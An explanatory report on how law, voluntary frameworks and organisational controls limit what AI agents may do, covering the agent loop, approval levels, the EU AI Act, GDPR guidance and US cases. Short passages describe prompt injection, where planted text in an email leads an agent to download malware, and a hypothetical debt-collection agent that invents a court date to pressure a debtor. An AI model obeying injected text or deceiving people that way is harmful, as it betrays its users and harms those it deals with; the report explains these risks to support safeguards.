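# Limits on what AI agents may do: law, voluntary frameworks and organisational controls before formal standards exist

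## What is an AI agent, and what is an action boundary?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as settling a customer's complaint or fixing a fault in a website, and the agent looks up records, sends messages, edits files, runs code or moves money until the task is done. Companies use agents in customer service, recruitment, programming and accounting, often with no person checking each step.

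Older automated software followed rules that a programmer wrote in advance for every action. In the AI agents that now concern lawmakers and security agencies, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) picks each action while the task is under way. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to decide which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. A rule that sets these limits is an action boundary. The law offers little direct help with setting them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, and the Commission describes its own thinking on them as preliminary.

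### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with ordinary software, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "scaffolding". The scaffolding gives the model a list of tools, which are functions outside the model such as "search the orders" or "issue a refund". To use a tool, the model outputs a request to run it, which is called a tool call.

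The OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that drives Codex, his company's programming agent, and he puts the same cycle at the heart of every agent:

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
2. The model receives the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call.
3. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
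4. The model receives the longer prompt, result included, and again returns a message or a tool call.
5. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked. On the first pass, the model outputs a call to search the orders, and the software returns a record of one €38 kettle delivered four days ago. On the second, the model retrieves the refund policy, which covers breakages for 30 days. On the third, it calls the refund function with the order number and the amount, and the payment system confirms. On the fourth, it writes to the customer that her refund is on its way. Real tasks can take many more steps; Bolin mentions hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

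Developers usually also train the model to plan, meaning that it can output a series of steps for the task, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). But the plan can change with every result. If the order record had shown no delivery, the model might have called the courier's tracking system next.

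It is hard to set limits on an agent because its steps can't be fully predicted or judged in isolation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two runs of the same agent on the same task may take different paths. Whether a step is acceptable also depends on the steps before it. An email that is routine after the agent has read a public help page may be a data breach after it has read another customer's file. However, after the model requests an action and before the tool runs, the software can check the request against a rule.

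### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot that only writes text leaves any action to its reader. If it recommends a refund that the shop's policy forbids, an employee can notice and ignore it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that people commonly use generative AI to make content for a human to use or act on, whereas an agent can plan and act without human intervention. When an agent makes a mistake, the action may be complete before anyone notices, and Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* adds that a changed record, a released payment or a sent message cannot always be undone. Someone therefore has to design a safeguard to replace the check that a chatbot's reader provides.

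Whether a system is a chatbot or an agent depends on the tools it can use, and a chat window is a poor guide to that. ChatGPT combines several models with web access and connections to other applications, so a product that looks like a chatbot may also take actions.

Tools also make prompt injection more dangerous. In this attack, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the text causes the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. This works because the loop puts whatever a tool returns into the same prompt as the user's request. The same attack on a text-only chatbot produces a bad answer, but an agent with tools can carry out the attacker's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that is secretly aimed at the agent monitoring the inbox and induces it to download malware.

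### A term without an agreed definition

There is no agreed definition of "agent". IMDA acknowledges this at the start of its framework, and the European Commission finds that people use the term inconsistently. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a survey of legal and policy definitions, found none in major treaties, statutes or regulations that was both widely adopted and binding. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that EU legislators deliberately left the term undefined and instead defined "AI system" by function, broadly enough to include agents, so that they would not have to amend the law whenever designs changed.

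The Commission sees broad agreement that an AI agent takes in information from its environment and carries out actions that may affect that environment. Nannini and colleagues add that an agent plans, uses external tools, takes intermediate steps without approval for each, and adjusts to results. Sources use the term "agentic AI" differently. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by an expert group at the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), it generally means several coordinated agents working over long periods. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate also apply it to a single agent.

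*Mind The Gap* warns that if regulators reserve the term for the most elaborate systems, they create a safe harbour for simpler agents that already plan and act through tools. Nannini and colleagues largely avoid this problem. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect, and they tell providers to begin with an inventory of actions. Because the kettle agent pays out money whatever it is called, an inventory seems the sounder starting point, at least for an organisation that has to set limits now.

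### Action-space and autonomy

Two properties determine how much an agent can do unsupervised, and IMDA keeps them apart. The action-space is the full set of actions an agent can take, which its tools and its permissions on those tools fix. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent in four versions:

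| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and puts new features and fixes into service independently |

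The version that reads any file can work unsupervised without breaking anything because it cannot change files. The version that changes files with approval has powers close to those of the fully independent one, so its safety depends on the approver or the procedure. IMDA groups these two safeguards together, but they work differently. Approval requires a person to review each step, while a fixed procedure narrows the agent's choices without requiring anyone to watch.

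Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate the same two properties, using "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, yet it may process many sums in the background without supervision. They argue that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with a model's ability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The argument holds as a matter of design, but low autonomy takes staff time, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale.

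IMDA also ties the two properties to different parts of risk. A wider scope of action makes a failure more damaging, while greater autonomy makes behaviour less predictable and so makes a failure more likely. IMDA lists access to external systems as a factor in both severity and likelihood, since an agent can leak data through that access and attackers can use it to get in. Some agents have an action-space that is hard to write down. A "computer use" agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can do nearly anything a person could do at that computer, and a list of named functions can't describe its limits.

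For the human side of autonomy, IMDA gives four levels of involvement:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
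- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval while it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

IMDA adapted these from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore's list has no equivalent of the consultant, who gives feedback and direction but may be unable to take over the work. IMDA also changed the lowest level, at which the user approves each action the agent proposes. In the original, the user plans and the agent helps on request, which gives the user much more control.

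### The three outcomes of an action boundary

A single level for a whole agent is often too coarse, because the same agent performs both harmless and risky actions within minutes. An action boundary applies to individual actions, separating those an agent may take alone from those that need approval and those it may not take at all.

The shop with the cracked kettle might let its agent look up orders and pay refunds of up to €50 without asking anyone. For a larger refund, the agent prepares the payment and waits for an employee to accept or reject it. The agent may never change the bank account that receives a refund, regardless of the amount or what the customer writes. Each tool call is therefore allowed, subject to approval, or barred. Barring an action removes it from the agent's action-space, while requiring approval keeps it available but lowers the agent's autonomy.

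Some products already use this structure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users set "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for each tool. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule for the same action. In the shop example, a general permission for small refunds would not override the ban on changing the account.

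Rules of this kind miss the combined effect of several tool calls when they apply to one call at a time. Ten refunds of €45 all pass a €50 limit, and only a rule that takes account of the earlier payments would stop the tenth.

Least privilege is an older principle from security engineering that gives a user or program only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of agents that break it: a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) extends the principle for agents so that access shrinks or grows as the task progresses, and any increase needs explicit authorisation.

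### Laws, standards, frameworks and policies

An action boundary may come from a law, a formal standard, a voluntary framework or an organisation's own policy. These differ in who writes them and whom they bind. All of them apply to people and organisations rather than to the agent, which is software. Those people and organisations then have to build the limit into tools, permissions and approval steps.

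A law comes from a legislature and binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree with it. Public authorities can penalise a breach. The AI Act places duties on several parties, including the provider that markets an AI system under its own name and the deployer that uses the system professionally.

A formal standard is a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts through a set procedure. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write what EU law calls harmonised standards. Companies may choose not to follow them, but once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

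Governments, industry groups and companies also write voluntary frameworks, which bind nobody by themselves. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents IMDA's framework as guidance for organisations. In October 2026, the ministry was still pointing to existing guidelines for the risks of agents while it reviewed its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A recommendation can become nearly universal in such documents without becoming law. Casper and colleagues found least privilege in guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, but noted that it was not yet an enforceable regulation.

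An organisation's own policy binds its staff through their employment, and its suppliers where their contracts include it. It is also the only one of these instruments that its author can turn directly into settings on a particular agent. For example, the University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they cannot reverse a "deny" rule that administrators have set centrally. The same page also describes a sandbox that restricts which files the agent's commands can reach, though users can widen that access themselves.

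## Which laws apply to an AI agent today?

Several laws apply to an AI agent in the EU. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI specifically, and its duties start on staggered dates. In July 2026 an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the heaviest duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection, cyber-security and product liability law also apply. Because of the postponement, data protection law currently matters more than the AI Act for many agents.

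### An agent as an AI system

An AI agent almost always counts as an "AI system", which is what most of the EU AI Act regulates. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the term. Following the Commission's guidelines, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, divides the definition into seven elements: a machine-based system, some autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and interaction with its environment.

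The shop's agent that refunds a cracked kettle easily meets the definition. It is software with an objective, and it works without an instruction for each step. It infers what to do next from the order record and the refund policy, and its output changes the shop's accounts. It does not have to learn from experience, because under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment. Nannini and colleagues read the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as covering both an agent that needs confirmation for every action and one that needs none.

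Inference separates agents from older automation. According to the Act's recitals, the definition does not cover a script that refunds every order marked "damaged" under a rule written entirely by staff, even though the script issues the same refunds an agent would.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added the word "agentic" to the Act, in a list of codes that describe which kinds of AI an outside assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The code creates no duties for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

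### The model and the system built on it

The EU AI Act regulates the language model inside an agent separately from the agent. The model counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. Its provider must then document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act treats the agent as an AI system, whose provider has separate duties.

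In the kettle example, three companies may be involved: one that trained the model, one that built and sells the customer-service agent, and the shop, which is the deployer. If the shop instead builds an agent on a bought-in model and runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definitions allow a provider to put a system into service for its own use.

Who made the model also affects who supervises the agent. The AI Office, part of the Commission, alone supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors. Codex, which runs on OpenAI's own models, would therefore normally come under the AI Office. National authorities would supervise the shop. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, order companies to give access to their AI systems, and impose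 periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model individually, and it notes that the model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in that decision. Providers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks. They can show that they do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

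Several commitments in the Code concern agents. When a signatory identifies risks, it considers the model's ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and use tools, including a computer's screen and keyboard. It also considers the tools and physical systems the model can reach, the degree of human oversight, and interactions with other AI. Its tests must match expected use, with equivalent scaffolding and tool access, because a model tested without tools may appear less capable than the agent built on it. The Code's list of possible safeguards includes techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways of identifying models and monitoring incidents.

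The Code binds only the few companies that make the largest models, and only to the extent that they sign it. It does not list permitted tools or help a shop decide whether its agent may pay a €200 refund.

### Rules for any agent: prohibited practices and literacy

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices, whatever kind of AI system is used. Most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The banned practices include social scoring, building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The fine for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

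For agents, the European Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. The manipulation ban applies when a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The other ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. A debt-collection agent that invents a court date to frighten a debtor into paying uses a deceptive technique, but whether it breaks the manipulation ban depends on how serious the resulting harm is. The Commission adds that providers may have to build in safeguards against such conduct. These safeguards matter because an agent told only to maximise repayments could start using this tactic without anyone asking it to.

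Since 2 December 2026, two further bans have covered AI that generates sexual material depicting children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks them if it intends such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system for that purpose. The provider is therefore responsible for technical limits on what the system can do. This is relevant to agents in general, and rare in the Act outside the high-risk rules.

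Every provider and deployer has a much milder duty to take measures that support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems. Before the 2026 amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The law now states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### Transparency under Article 50

Article 50 is the part of the Act most likely to apply to ordinary business agents. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, a provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* expressly includes agents and sets four conditions for the duty to apply: the product is an AI system, its design allows a genuine two-way exchange, it communicates directly rather than through a human intermediary,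 and a natural person is on the other side. The duty does not cover agents that work only in the background or only exchange data with other machines.

An agent may well contact people other than its user. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, written about the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the agent must tell these people too that it is an AI if the provider cannot reliably rule out such contact. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would have to tell whoever answers.

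Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video also have to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, exclude source code, short sequences of characters, and output that passes only between machines without any human seeing it. A programming agent's code therefore needs no mark, and most tool calls seem to be exempt under the same exclusions.

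Deployers have narrower duties. They must label deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is used on them. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Two routes to high-risk status

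The Act's most demanding system rules apply only to high-risk systems, and there are two ways to become one.

Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. An agent that adjusts the dose of an infusion pump would probably qualify. In 2026 the legislators narrowed this route. A system used solely for convenience, user assistance or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health or safety still does. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

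The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list doesn't include anything the kettle agent does, but the system would be high-risk if the shop also let it assess customers' creditworthiness before offering payment by instalments.

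Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The provider must document why the exception applies and register the system. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

For both routes, classification depends largely on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation that year, gives the details. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* points out that keeping a human involved does not remove high-risk status, because it changes neither the purpose nor the area of use.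 Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from a vendor of privacy software, adds that the draft treats components that jointly influence an Annex III decision as one system. If the final version keeps that reading, a company could not avoid the rules by dividing recruitment among several small agents.

### One agent, two uses

Two companies may use identical software, an agent built from a language model, access to a folder of files and an email tool, for different tasks. In one company, the agent reads job applications, ranks the candidates and drafts rejection emails. In the other, it reads meeting transcripts, writes summaries and sends them to the participants.

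| | Screening CVs | Summarising meetings |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk route** | Annex III, employment | None |
| **Main AI Act duties** | All high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027, plus Article 50 where it applies | At most Article 50 |
| **Data protection law** | Applies now, possibly including the rules on automated decisions | Applies now, but the rules on automated decisions rarely matter |

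Nannini and colleagues classify recruitment agents as high-risk under the EU AI Act, whereas for agents that research and summarise, they list Article 50 as the main provision triggered. A recruitment agent can't rely on the Act's exception for preparatory tasks, because ranking candidates by their personal characteristics is profiling. On the Commission's draft reading, the agent is still high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

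A new use can change the meeting agent's class even if its code stays the same. If a manager starts using its summaries to score employees' performance, that use falls within Annex III, which covers evaluating workers as well as recruiting them. If the agent also infers employees' emotions from their voices, Article 5 bans that practice.

How much an agent can do has little effect on whether the Act classes it as high-risk. A CV-screening agent is high-risk even if it can only read files and produce a list. A programming agent that can delete a company's entire customer database usually isn't, unless it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure or a regulated product. This follows from the Act's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves many consequential actions outside the strictest rules.

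### What high-risk systems have to do

Four articles matter most for an agent's actions:

- **Article 9, risk management.** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduces them and tests the result. It repeats this throughout the system's life.
- **Article 12, logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor its operation.
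- **Article 14, human oversight.** The design must let people understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cyber-security.** The system must perform consistently and resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, which for an agent would include prompt injection.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs they control for at least six months. People disagree about how far these requirements limit particular actions, and the harmonised standards that should give them technical detail are late.

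### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company that buys and deploys an agent takes over the provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

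With agents, a company is most likely to become a provider unintentionally by changing the system's purpose. For example, if an employer licenses a general office assistant and writes a standing instruction telling it to rank job applicants, the employer has given the system a purpose listed in Annex III. The employer then becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's obligations, from risk management to conformity assessment, even though nobody has changed the code.

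As amended in 2026, the European Commission's *Article 25* then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A breach can now lead to a fine. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Sellers of general-purpose assistants have an obvious reason to say so in their terms, and the employer could then owe all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them. However, Secure Privacy reports that under the draft guidelines, a disclaimer does not protect a seller whose marketing encourages the high-risk use.

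Agents also depend on tools from other companies. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of the models, tools and services it integrates. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If an agent is built largely from open-source connectors, the suppliers of many of its parts may therefore have no duty to give its provider any information about them.

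### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, confirms the new dates for high-risk systems. The legislators' stated reasons for the delay were that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. With the dates that the amendment left alone, the timetable is as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most Article 5 prohibitions; the duty on AI literacy |
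| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking of output from generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

High-risk systems already on the market when their compliance date arrives are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption applies to a type of system rather than to each copy. If a provider lawfully sells one unit in November 2027, it may keep selling the same design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

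A recruitment agent launched before December 2027 could remain outside the high-risk rules for years if its design does not change significantly. But its provider will probably want to replace the model or add tools during that time, and would have to decide whether each update counts as a significant change. The amendment does not define that term for software that changes every few weeks.

### Data protection and the Spanish guidance

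The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any agent that handles personal data in the course of an organisation's work, whatever the agent's class under the AI Act. It assigns responsibility to a controller, who decides why and how to use the data, and to processors, who act on the controller's behalf. An agent calls many outside services, so it can be hard to tell who holds which role.

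Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed official guidance on this problem, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, in February 2026. It treats an agent as a means of processing data. The organisation that chooses to use one remains responsible, as it would be if an employee did the work with other software. A company that supplies the agent as a service, and handles customers' data for that purpose, is normally a processor. Some recipients of data are controllers in their own right. For example, when a clinic's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, the insurer is responsible for what it does with them.

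The AEPD therefore tells controllers to document the agent's data flows and identify each third party and its legal role. They also need to update their records of processing and inform people if their data will reach new recipients. An agent should not be able to accept other companies' terms automatically without some control, since a click on a pop-up could create a legal relationship that nobody in the organisation intended.

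Two of its examples show how data protection law applies to an agent's individual steps. In the first, an agent needs to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, but it would then process everyone else's data as well. Asking the organiser about that one employee achieves the same purpose. In the second, a customer-service agent stores past complaints to improve later answers. The controller needs to consider whether to keep personal data in the agent's memory at all, and on what legal basis the agent may use one customer's data when it serves another.

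Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions, which include explicit consent, come with safeguards such as the right to human intervention. The AEPD stresses that much of what agents do falls outside this article. An agent that selects events and sends staff summaries that match their interests makes no such decision. The CV agent is a harder case because of the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking that recruiters rarely question could count as the decision, even though a person signs the letter.

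For actions outside Article 22, such as sending an email with an attachment, the AEPD treats the danger to confidentiality as a risk to manage and recommends designing certain actions to be reversible. It also cites the "Rule of 2", a minimum threshold from security engineering, under which an agent should have further safeguards if it combines exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive information and the ability to act automatically. An assistant that reads any incoming email, can search the user's files and sends replies on its own combines all three. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or the human supervisor as a threat, so a controller can't meet its duties merely by telling staff to check the agent's work.

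The guidance is not directly binding, and other national authorities may interpret the GDPR differently. But it interprets a law that is already in force and carries large fines, and it is detailed enough to address individual tool calls. For an organisation setting limits in December 2026, it is probably more useful than anything in the AI Act's high-risk chapter.

### Cyber-security and product liability

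The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU that connect to other devices or networks. It probably covers an agent that users install on their computers, but generally not one that they reach only through a website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The main duties, including secure design and vulnerability handling, apply from 11 December 2027. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, subject to conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act.

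The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective agent can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. In early December 2026 the directive had not yet taken effect. Member states had until 9 December to write it into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

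The directive does not cover much of the harm that business agents could cause. It covers the loss of data that people do not use professionally, so a family could claim if a defective agent destroyed its photo archive. A business could not claim under the directive if its agent deleted its customer database or paid out hundreds of mistaken refunds. It would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law.

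### State law and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act, and its states mostly approach agents through liability, employment and consumer law. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, addresses autonomy most directly. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A shop, for example, could not escape a claim just by pointing out that no employee had chosen the action. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation or fault.

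Other Californian rules apply only to certain developers or decisions. Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, to notify people and in many cases let them opt out. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to give notice when they use it in recruitment and other employment decisions.

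Older law determines whether an agent can commit its user to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but a company that lets an agent place orders should still assume that the orders bind it.

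Courts are now working out who is legally responsible for an AI agent's conduct towards third parties. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for jobs with its customers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let his case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the traditional legal sense, because they had delegated a task to it. If that theory prevails, a vendor of recruitment software could be directly liable under federal discrimination law, alongside the employer.

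Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts to shop for them while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argues that an agent acting for a user has the same rights as the user. The dispute is over whether the account holder's permission is enough or the website's owner must also agree, and the answer will affect every agent that logs in to someone else's service.

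## Does the EU AI Act limit what an agent may do?

The EU AI Act limits an agent's actions mostly indirectly. It bans a few practices but contains no general list of permitted and forbidden actions. For high-risk systems, it will also require providers to reduce risks, design for human oversight and show that the system performs reliably. A provider that takes these duties seriously will restrict what its agent can do. For an agent outside the high-risk class, such as the shop's refund agent, almost nothing in the Act bears on whether a particular tool call should go ahead.

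The European Commission holds that the EU AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are sufficient to cover agents, and says it will consider further strategies if necessary. Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, agree that the Act reaches agents and addresses their risks in principle, but find it hard to apply to systems that keep changing after sale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt are more critical in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They argue that the problem is the Act's "fit" rather than its scope, because legislators assumed that a risk comes from one technical product and that someone can assess it at a fixed time and assign it to a known party.

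There is a good case for a law that doesn't mention agents. The same tool call can be trivial or serious, since an email may contain a meeting summary or a job rejection, and a statutory list of tool calls would have to treat both alike. The list would also go out of date quickly. But legislators have already departed from this neutrality once. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short history and timeline, says that Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's original proposal. Gardhouse and colleagues think this late addition left the new duties underspecified. Neutrality is therefore a sensible default, but that doesn't show that the existing text works for agents.

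### Powerful agents outside the high-risk class

Classification depends largely on the intended purpose, so a provider might call its product a general assistant and leave the risky uses to its customers. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents with large effects could escape the main duties this way. They cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study predates the final Act, so it is weak evidence about the current law. Gardhouse and colleagues' own examples are stronger evidence. For instance, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as part of a "vocational training institution".

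Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an AI system such as a general assistant is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Any exclusions must be concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts and advertising. Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

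If the final guidelines keep this rule, a general office agent will be high-risk until its provider limits it. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to use technical limits as well as contractual ones, because a general disclaimer is not enough if the agent's tools make a high-risk use trivially easy. A provider might, for example, block connections to recruitment software. This would give providers of ordinary agents a reason to restrict what those agents can do, which the Act rarely does. However, the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

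The guidelines don't cover actions outside the listed uses, such as a programming agent deleting a customer database. The Commission reviews the list in Annex III every year, but Article 7 lets it add uses only within the eight existing areas.

The Act's high-risk rules protect people's health, safety and rights, so it seems right to leave the loss of a company's database to its contracts and its security team. That reasoning is less convincing for an agent that acts for a consumer. Nannini and colleagues find that if an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, no EU law requires its provider to show before sale that its normal operation won't harm people. The General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover standalone software, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers only security.

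### Human oversight without a list of actions

Article 14, on human oversight, sets a specific approval rule for only one kind of high-risk system, the kind that identifies people remotely from biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some police, migration and border uses.

For other high-risk systems, Nannini and colleagues derive a test from the words "appropriate and proportionate" in the same article. The provider estimates the risk that remains if the agent acts without approval. If that risk is acceptable, no one has to approve the action. If the action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the design needs to let someone intervene in time, such as through a confirmation step, because a later review is not enough. Under this test, a recruitment agent could book interviews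 without approval but would probably need approval to reject a candidate. Two careful providers could still reach different but defensible answers about the rejection.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger that someone defined in advance, so it is little help in a situation nobody foresaw. Returning the system to a "safe state" may be impossible once it has sent money or messages. They add that it is unclear whether deployers must install the oversight measures that the provider designed.

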